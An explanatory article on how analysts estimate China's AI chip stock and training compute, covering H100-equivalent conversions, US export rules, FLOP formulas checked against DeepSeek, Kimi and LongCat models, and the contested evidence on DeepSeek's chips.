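# How outsiders estimate China's AI training runs and computing power

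## What is being estimated, and in what units

AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers use them for training, which means adjusting a model's numerical weights over weeks or months until the model performs well. They also use them for inference, which means running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. Nvidia, an American company, is the largest seller of these chips, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted which of them Chinese customers may buy. China publishes no full account of the AI chips it has, and its laboratories disclose only parts of their training runs, so analysts, journalists and governments elsewhere estimate both from outside.

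They do not all estimate the same thing. "Compute" can mean the computing capacity used to train or run AI models, or the amount of calculation that a task takes, and public debate about China's compute confuses three quantities:

- the calculation that went into one training run
- the stock of AI chips physically inside China at a given date
- the chips in other countries that Chinese firms can use through a rental or cloud contract, an arrangement known as remote access

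The size of a training run is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication, and a large run takes 10^24 of them (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) or more. At top speed, which no real run sustains, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform 10^24 operations in just under six days, and 6,000 would do it in about a day. A modest figure for a training run is therefore poor evidence that a company is short of chips. The company may have used a small part of its fleet, or all of it briefly, and the chips may run experiments or serve customers the rest of the time.

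Another error is to confuse chips inside China with chips that Chinese firms can access abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts both, and more than a third of its total is outside China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, covers only chips that smugglers physically moved into the country. By ChinaTalk's numbers, smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the stock inside China, but only about a sixth of everything Chinese firms can access.

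### Counting in H100-equivalents

A count of chips is not much use because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Analysts instead use the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses a quantity of chips as the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit arithmetic speed. 8-bit numbers are short, low-precision numbers that AI chips can process quickly. The H100 was the leading AI chip of 2023 and much of 2024, so it is a convenient unit of comparison.

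Take the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H20 at 296 trillion, so one H20 is worth 296 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers lawfully bought 1,495,352 H20s. Multiply by 0.15 and about 1.5 million chips shrink to about 224,000 H100e. (Ignore the seven-digit precision. Nobody counted these chips one by one.)

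That conversion understates how useful the H20 is for running models. A model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each new token the chip has to fetch the weights it needs from memory again. Fetching the weights often takes longer than the arithmetic, so faster memory can produce faster answers even on a chip with slow arithmetic. The H20's memory delivers 4.0 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the standard H100. Measured by memory speed, the same 1.5 million H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the usual figure.

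That larger number doesn't apply to all inference. Reading a long prompt, or answering many users in one batch, takes much more arithmetic per memory access, and then the H20 falls behind. But ChinaTalk, which uses H100e throughout, accepts that the H20 is arguably the stronger of the two chips for inference. Inference is also a big share of the work. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites an expectation that inference will take up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026.

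H100e also leaves out memory capacity, software quality and the connections between chips, which matter when thousands of chips train one model together. Chinese chips may also not run at their advertised speeds, and even the advertised speeds vary. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports specifications for Huawei's Ascend 910B, one of the main Chinese AI chips, that range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

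Estimators usually handle this kind of doubt with a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a range instead of a single value, and a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each range and calculates the total. ChinaTalk did this 200,000 times for its smuggling figure. The middle result becomes the headline number, and the spread of the results gives the 90% interval, which the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The interval depends on the input ranges, so the true value can easily lie outside it if the estimator has overlooked a whole smuggling route.

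### The export rules and the chips they produced

Most of the odd chip names in these counts exist because of US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. It set limits on arithmetic speed and on the speed of the connection between chips, and so barred the A100, Nvidia's flagship since 2020. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These kept roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections, which was enough to pass. (An H800 still counts as one full H100e, since the unit ignores exactly the feature that Nvidia cut.)

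In October 2023 BIS barred those two as well and set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has low arithmetic speed but fast memory, and began shipping it in February 2024. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, and sales stopped. The US lifted that restriction in July 2025, but Epoch AI notes that China then restricted H20 imports and sales did not resume.

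The dates below come mostly from You and colleagues, and the conversions follow ChinaTalk's.

| Nvidia chip | Lawful sale to China | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 to October 2022 | 0.32 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 0.32 |
| H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 1.0 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 0.15 |
| H200 | 2026, under licence | 1.0 |
| B200 | none | about 2.5 |

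The H200 is the surprising entry because it is a full-strength chip, with the H100's arithmetic speed and more and faster memory. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would allow its sale to China, and a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Under the rule, officials judge each licence application on its merits instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

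The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200's TPP is about 15,800. Here, at least, the regulators took account of memory speed, which H100e leaves out. Exporters must also report how many of the chip they have shipped in the United States, and may send China and Macau no more than half that number. IFP calculated that the cap would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million by January.

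### What followed the H200 opening

Deliveries of those chips were still negligible in mid-July, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. By then the delay came largely from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August, James (2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

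About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Kress put sales for the quarter to 25 October at $2.4 billion, but did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. According to the same report, several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

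These figures are hard to reconcile. IFP gives a reported price of about $27,000 per chip for Chinese buyers. At that price, $2.4 billion buys roughly 89,000 H200s, and the 600,000 in Hong Kong would cost about $16 billion. So most of them must fall outside that quarter's sales, perhaps because no customer had yet paid for them.

US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so someone working from American export records might well count these chips in China's stock, while someone estimating what mainland laboratories can actually use would leave them out. The choice changes the estimate by 600,000 H100e, more than the roughly 460,000 that ChinaTalk gives for all the foreign chips China had lawfully bought before the H200 opening.

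### The remote-access rule

According to Epoch AI, US rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips in other countries until this autumn, subject to checks on who they were and what they were doing. An interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS (2026) says it should stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the rule's terms. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Sites already above the threshold have 90 days,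 until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It formally scraps most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration never enforced. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change. Any pre-November estimate of overseas rentals describes the market under the earlier, looser rules.

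### Who uses the estimates

The most direct user is BIS, which has to judge under the January rule whether selling H200s to China would leave American customers with fewer chips. The rule gives no method for working that out, and IFP's report is an attempt to supply one. It estimates that every 100,000 new H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of the more powerful B200s, because the two chips need the same scarce memory. It also estimates that a million H200s would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as all the AI chips China could make in 2026. That comparison depends on an estimate of Chinese production, so an error in that estimate would affect the advice on licences.

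Members of Congress face similar questions over bills such as the AI OVERWATCH Act, which covers chip exports, and the Remote Access Security Act, which covers rentals. ChinaTalk wants its count to help officials judge how well the export controls are working and how far ahead the United States is. It also argues that Washington should make cloud companies identify their customers, which would replace much of the guesswork with records. All four big American cloud providers declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms. The newsletter says it hopes the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own.

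## Calculating a training run from published model details

Outsiders can estimate a single training run more easily than a country's stock of chips, because developers often publish most of the inputs. One standard method uses the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and the other uses the chips and how long they ran. If a developer has published enough for both, outsiders can compare the results to check whether the developer's account is consistent.

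### The two formulas

The model-based method multiplies three numbers:

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's numerical weights. The 6 is the number of operations per active weight for each training token. To predict the next token, the model uses each active weight in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working back through the model to find how each weight should change takes about twice as much calculation, or another 4 FLOP.

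The formula counts only active parameters because most large Chinese models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many small sub-networks (the experts) and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Putting the total into the formula would give an answer 18 times too large.

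The formula is an approximation. Among other things, it ignores the computation used by attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. That computation grows as texts get longer.

The hardware-based method looks like this:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × MFU

A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and the factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. MFU, or model FLOP utilisation, is the share of the chip's peak speed used for the model's own calculations. MFU is well below 100% in large runs because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

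Developers use the hardware formula for planning. The team behind a model backed by the South Korean government had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, or about 860,000 GPU-hours, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The team calculated how many FLOP this would provide and designed the model to fit that fixed budget.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains the inputs for both methods. The model-based one gives:

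6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

For the hardware side, DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. The chips were H800s, which peak at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed they could have done:

2.664 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The model needed only 3.3 × 10^24, so the MFU must have been about 35%.

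That percentage depends on which peak speed you use. An H800 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit. The MFU is about 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak. The 16-bit figure is still more useful for comparing V3 with models trained in 16-bit.

Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model, offers a check on the 35% figure. It uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours, which implies an MFU of about 35%. Meta's own figure is higher, at 38% to 43%, probably because the total hours include stoppages and later stages that pull the average down. DeepSeek therefore claimed about the same efficiency as Meta, on a chip with the same arithmetic speed.

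The comparison is imperfect because V3's experts sit on separate chips and have to exchange data constantly over the H800's slower connections, which should lower the MFU, while 8-bit arithmetic should raise it. But 35% is plausible without a secret stock of better chips.

The GPU-hours also fit DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months. Spread across its reported cluster of 2,048 H800s, 2.664 million GPU-hours comes to about 1,300 hours, or 54 days.

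This last check is weaker than it looks, though. DeepSeek also says each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly 2,664,000. DeepSeek probably multiplied a rounded rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up logged hours. If so, the figures agree because DeepSeek derived one from another, and the total may omit time lost to broken machines.

The formulas would not catch every false claim either. If DeepSeek had used twice as many GPU-hours as it reported, the true MFU would be about 17% on the 16-bit measure, which is poor but possible for a new design on a weakened chip, and the published model would look the same. The method is better at catching claims of implausibly high efficiency. If DeepSeek had reported a quarter of the hours it did, its chips would have had to run at about 140% of their 16-bit peak, or 70% of their 8-bit peak, which is twice the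 efficiency Meta achieved in 16-bit.

### What the released files prove

Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights, so outsiders can confirm the architecture. One example is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, 92 of which contain 896 experts each. The dimensions it gives imply that each expert has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or about 33 million, parameters. Across all 92 layers, the experts total 2.72 trillion parameters, close to the 2.78 trillion given for the whole model in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's summary of Moonshot's report.

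For each token, K3 uses only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer. Subtracting the parameters of the other 880 experts in each layer from the model's total leaves about 106 billion. Moonshot reports 104.2 billion active parameters, and rounding in the total is enough to explain the difference.

The same numbers are in the configuration file that comes with the weights, so outsiders don't have to trust the model card. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper from outside Moonshot, takes K3's layer structure from that file.

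The files can also contradict a company's marketing. The food-delivery company Meituan advertises that its LongCat 2.0 model can handle a million tokens of text at once. But in *LongCat 2.0*, a review for the software company eesel, Nugraha (2026) found that the released configuration sets the limit at 262,144 tokens.

Outsiders cannot check the number of training tokens, the GPU-hours or the type of chip this way, because the weights contain no record of the training run. They have to take those figures on trust or infer them from indirect evidence.

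### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek's total for training V3 is 2.788 million GPU-hours. This includes pre-training, 119,000 hours to extend the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 hours of post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get a cost of $5.576 million.

The company said openly that this covers only the official training of V3. It excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which developers remove or change one part of a model to see what that part contributes. It also leaves out:

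- failed and abandoned runs
- the generation and preparation of training data
- salaries
- the purchase of the chips and the data centre around them

The $2 rental price covers only part of the hardware cost, because it spreads the cost of a chip over years of use. DeepSeek still needed access to the whole cluster, and how many chips it has in total is a separate question.

The report itself shows one of the omissions. DeepSeek used an early version of R1, its reasoning model, as a teacher for V3 during post-training, and the 5,000 hours can hardly include training that teacher.

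Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, suggest that the final training run may be a fifth or less of all the compute that goes into a leading model. If that held for V3, DeepSeek would have used at least 14 million GPU-hours in total, worth $28 million at its own price per GPU-hour. The article doesn't explain how it arrived at a fifth, so the figure is best treated as an informed guess. It also covers only compute, not salaries.

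The $294,000 figure for R1 is even easier to misread, because it covers only the extra training that taught V3's finished base model to reason. DeepSeek published the figure in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing R1. It counted 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself, for a total of 147,000 hours at $2 each.

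To build R1 from scratch, a company would also have to pay to train the V3 base model, which brings the total to about $5.9 million. This excludes the cost of research, failed runs and staff.

### DeepSeek V4: tokens but no hours

DeepSeek disclosed less about V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026, but the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the inputs for the model-based formula. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times V3's total. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

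The V4 report also describes the architecture, training software and post-training stages in detail. But its introduction has no table of GPU-hours and dollars like the one in the V3 report's introduction, and its table of contents lists no section on compute clusters, which the V3 report also had. This leaves no inputs for the hardware formula, so nobody can repeat the cross-check that worked for V3.

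Training V4-Pro on V3's 2,048 H800s, at the same MFU, would have taken about 7.9 million GPU-hours, or 160 days. DeepSeek probably didn't take that long, which would mean it used more chips or faster ones.

It is also unclear who made the chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but "training" covers several stages. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that DeepSeek's Huawei chips could plausibly have handled much of the post-training, but they found no proof that pre-training ran on Huawei hardware.

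### LongCat 2.0: working out the chip from its memory

Meituan's LongCat 2.0, released on 30 June 2026, attracted attention for its hardware. The company said it had trained the model on more than 50,000 "AI ASICs", chips designed specifically for AI, and presented them as an alternative to Nvidia's chips.

LongCat uses between 33 and 56 billion parameters depending on the token, averaging about 48 billion, and Meituan says it trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens. The training run therefore took about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as V4-Pro.

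Identifying the chip is harder, because Meituan named neither the model nor the maker. Many news reports called the chips Chinese, but Nugraha points out that Meituan's launch post doesn't use the word. There are signs that the chips were not Nvidia's. *DORA* (2026), a paper on Meituan's system for reinforcement learning, mentions "a production cluster of non-CUDA accelerators" (CUDA is the software platform for Nvidia's chips). The newsletter article *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that Meituan's engineering efforts included work on HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips.

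The best clue to which chips Meituan used is their memory. Its launch post says they have much less "per-device memory" than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham used this to rule out some chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes and its 950 series has 112 to 144, so neither seems to fit. The older Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes, which does fit, as would a similar chip from another Chinese maker.

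I'm afraid the argument has a hole in it, though.

The 910C is two processors in one package, and *AMLA* (2025), a paper on programming Ascend chips, reports that each has its own 64 gigabytes of memory. If Meituan's engineers counted each processor as a device, the 910C fits as well as the 910B does.

Meituan also says that it grouped its chips into "superpods" of up to 48 machines. Huawei sells a system of that size, which *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes as 48 servers holding 384 Ascend 910Cs. The match may be a coincidence, but it is too early to rule out the 910C.

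The 10^25 FLOP figure depends only on the model and its data, but the length of the run also depends on the chip. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume 910Bs at an MFU of 30%, a figure that Huawei reported for a different model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They also assume that the cluster made progress only 40% to 75% of the time, because of failures, restarts and communication delays. Their central estimate is 1.7 million accelerator-days (one accelerator-day is one chip running for a day), or about 33 days on 50,000 chips.

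Published peak speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. Across that range, the same assumptions give an estimate of 1.3 to 3.5 million accelerator-days, or 26 to 69 days.

This rough arithmetic can expose a mistake in Meituan's publicity for *LongCat-2.0*. A model card posted before the weights came out put pre-training at "millions of accelerator-hours". By August, when Nugraha quoted the card, the unit had changed to accelerator-days, which are 24 times as long. Only accelerator-days are plausible, because finishing in 5 million accelerator-hours would have required each chip to sustain about 560 trillion operations per second, far above the 910B's peak and at least 70% of the peak of two such processors together.

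### Kimi K3: a guess at the tokens

The missing input for Kimi K3 is the number of training tokens. The summary of Moonshot's report covers the architecture and post-training at length but has no figures for tokens, GPU-hours or chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say Moonshot has not disclosed its training corpus, so they used LongCat's 35 trillion tokens and estimated 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The plain formula gives a slightly lower number: 6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25. The article doesn't explain the difference. Its figure may include an allowance for work that the formula leaves out, or the token count may have been closer to 38 trillion.

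That 10% hardly matters next to the uncertainty about the tokens:

| Assumed training tokens | FLOP for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion (the figure for its predecessor, Kimi K2) | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 25 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 35 trillion (LongCat 2.0's figure) | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10^25 |

The estimate for K3 is between 1 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming Moonshot did nothing unusual. Even the top of that range is below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach it, more than four times what Meituan reported for LongCat.

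Moonshot also says that K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of K2, meaning that it gets a better model from a given amount of computation. This figure doesn't help outsiders estimate how much computation Moonshot used to train K3.

On these estimates, none of the 2026 models here used as much pre-training compute as Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024. Yet they are much better models, because developers have learned to get more out of each FLOP. The same trend appears within single companies. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's September base model performs about as well as V4-Pro's with far fewer active parameters. A low FLOP figure is therefore only weak evidence that a model is bad.

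### Why reinforcement learning and synthetic data weaken the formula

All these totals cover pre-training only. Leaving out post-training made little difference for V3, where it took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours. It is more likely to cause a significant underestimate for the 2026 models, which went through much more elaborate post-training.

For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate all of these "teachers". Moonshot trained nine teachers for K3. For training and evaluation, it also created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where a model can practise tasks.

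Much of this work is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, because the model is only predicting at this stage. Training on the attempt takes the usual 6.

Suppose a developer generates four tokens for every one it trains on and discards the rest. Each training token then takes 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 FLOP per parameter, more than twice the 6 FLOP in the formula. Running the scoring systems and teacher models takes additional computation. Developers rarely publish how many tokens they generated, so outsiders can't correct for this extra computation.

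The hardware formula, by contrast, can overestimate the computation used in reinforcement learning if an analyst knows the GPU-hours but assumes the usual 35% MFU. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers. During that work, chips often wait for data from memory, so their MFU can be far lower than in pre-training.

The standard estimate can miss the computing used in post-training. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek published an updated V4-Flash with the same architecture and size as the April preview. The company said additional post-training had made the new version substantially better than the much larger V4-Pro preview on several coding and agent tests. The pre-training formula gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for both versions of Flash.

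Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote, causes a similar undercount. The formula includes the computation used to train on the text but not the computation used to write it. The undercount grows with the amount of text the developer discards. If a model of V4-Pro's size had written a tenth of V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens, with no drafts discarded, the writing would have added only about 3% to the total. If it had written ten drafts for each one that DeepSeek kept, the writing would have added about a third. If another company's model wrote the text, that computation ran on the other company's chips and should not be counted in an estimate for DeepSeek.

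## How many chips one laboratory has: the case of DeepSeek

A training run shows only the minimum number of chips a company must have. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s were enough to train V3 in about two months, but 50,000 such chips could in principle have done the same work in a little over two days.

Counting the research behind the model barely raises the minimum number of chips DeepSeek needed. Even if the whole project took five times as many GPU-hours as the final run, in line with Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's guess, the same 2,048 chips could have done the work in a little over nine months. Any higher estimate of DeepSeek's chip count has to rest on other evidence, most of which comes from anonymous sources.

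### High-Flyer's A100s

The oldest and best-supported claim about DeepSeek's chips concerns early purchases by Liang Wenfeng, who now runs the company. Liang co-founded High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of, which uses AI to trade. He began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Fortune (2025). One business partner remembered him talking about building a 10,000-chip cluster.

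He got his cluster, which had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a Washington think tank report that cites the same newspaper. Only four other Chinese companies had that many, all of them big technology firms. The US had not yet restricted the A100, so High-Flyer had no reason to hide the purchase. At 0.32 H100e each, 10,000 A100s come to 3,200 H100e.

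### The 50,000 Hoppers

The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips began as a best guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. Hopper is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, H800 and H20. The claim spread widely after DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, sometimes in the much stronger form of "50,000 H100s".

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, corrected that version and gave a breakdown. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s. CSIS gives SemiAnalysis's figure for the H20s as 30,000 and adds High-Flyer's A100s:

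| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,700 |

Half the chips in the table are H20s, but they provide only a sixth of the total computing power. Some of them may never have arrived, since the US stopped H20 sales in April 2025.

The evidence for these numbers is thin. CSIS says they come from anonymous industry sources, and SemiAnalysis sells its detailed model to clients. Patel and colleagues put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, but they say they are "confident" only that the figure is above $500 million. At the same average cost per chip, $500 million would buy fewer than 19,000 chips.

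The H800s are the least controversial part of the estimate. The analyst Ben Thompson, cited by CSIS, argues that many of DeepSeek's design choices suit chips with slow connections, the H800's particular weakness. So DeepSeek almost certainly had H800s and designed its models around them, though it could also have had H100s. Patel and colleagues also mention job advertisements in which DeepSeek boasted of access to tens of thousands of GPUs. That supports a large fleet, but the number would include the old A100s.

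The 10,000 H100s are the serious accusation, because Nvidia could never lawfully sell that chip in China.

### What US officials alleged, and what they showed

In June 2025 a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s. The official also said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the export controls, but wouldn't say whether it had succeeded, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The published account includes no chip count or supporting documents.

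Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s, according to the technology news site Fudzilla. Fudzilla also reported that Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case allegedly linked to shipments to DeepSeek.

In December 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarised a more specific report that DeepSeek was developing its next model on Blackwells, the generation after Hopper. The chips reportedly first went into data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, and after they passed inspection there, the installations were dismantled and the chips were shipped to China. The sources were unnamed, and Bloomberg's summary gives no number of chips.

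Documents finally appeared in January 2026, but they concerned a different chip. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about records the committee had obtained from Nvidia. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that Moolenaar cited them as proof that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that the help was with H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. The letter therefore supports DeepSeek's own account of which chips it used.

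In February, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official declined to say how the US knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs of American chips. This makes the accusation hard to test, because finding no such signs would not count against it.

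The quantities are at least plausible. The forthcoming model was presumably V4, and training its larger version at V3's efficiency would have taken about 7.9 million H800-hours. About 2,200 Blackwells could do that work in two months, so DeepSeek would not have needed a huge number of smuggled chips.

### The leaked transcript

In July 2026, a purported transcript of a four-hour meeting in May between Liang and investors appeared online. Zhang reported its main figures in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* for Yicai, a Chinese business news service. According to the document, DeepSeek had computing resources equal to about 20,000 Nvidia "H-series" chips, and most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months.

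Neither DeepSeek nor Liang has confirmed that the transcript is authentic. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company suspended its next funding round, partly because online reports of the comments had frustrated Liang. That suggests the transcript is at least partly genuine, although invented quotes could have frustrated him too.

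The transcript certainly contains mistakes. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter that translated part of it, warns of possible errors. In one passage, Liang discusses whether a coding agent can reach "office" level or "MIS" level. These are probably mistranscriptions of Opus and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic. The software could have transcribed a number wrongly as well.

According to the transcript, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, which Liang equated with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips. Another passage equates 200,000 of the Huawei chips with 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which is the same four-to-one ratio. The Huawei figures are therefore at least consistent with each other, but there is no similar check on the figure of 20,000.

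Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that the ratio is closer to 4.5 or 5 to one in raw arithmetic, which would make the 16,000 chips worth about 8,000 to 9,000 H100e. For training a large model, they think one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends.

These chips are probably not part of the 20,000. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes them as an allocation, and the transcript dates Huawei's 950 systems to the second half of 2026, after the meeting. DeepSeek had relied mainly on Nvidia until then. SemiAnalysis had earlier reported that DeepSeek ran most of its inference on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed training of its next model.

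Another claim is that DeepSeek got results comparable to those of leading US companies with a twentieth of their compute, while running 12 to 18 months behind. Much of that saving may come from being late. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year. At that rate, matching an American model 12 to 18 months later takes a quarter to an eighth of the original compute. DeepSeek's own efficiency would then account for only a 2.5- to 5-fold saving.

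Even the one-twentieth figure is imprecise. In the transcript, Liang calls it a "narrative", and in the same answer he puts the lag at between six months and two years. It is also unclear whether he was comparing training runs or whole fleets of chips, so multiplying 20,000 by 20 is not a reliable way to estimate an American company's stock of chips.

### Can the two estimates both be right?

SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hoppers in January 2025 converts to only 24,500 H100e, so most of the gap between it and the May 2026 estimate of 20,000 H100e comes from the units.

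But if most of the 20,000 had arrived in the previous two months, DeepSeek had less than 10,000 H100e before that. Part of SemiAnalysis's estimate, at least 14,500 H100e, would then again be unaccounted for.

High-Flyer might have the chips missing from Liang's count. Patel and colleagues say the hedge fund and DeepSeek share their chips and use them for trading as well as AI, so Liang may have counted only DeepSeek's part. But High-Flyer would then be keeping more than four times the computing power of its original 10,000 A100s, which is a lot for a hedge fund. Undelivered H20s could explain at most another 4,500 H100e. "H-series" is also a vague unit, and Liang may not have converted older chips by their arithmetic speed.

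The simplest explanation is that SemiAnalysis's estimate was too high. Without the H100s and H20s, the estimate would be 10,000 H800s, which roughly fits the transcript. Liang may instead have given investors a low figure, or the transcript may be wrong.

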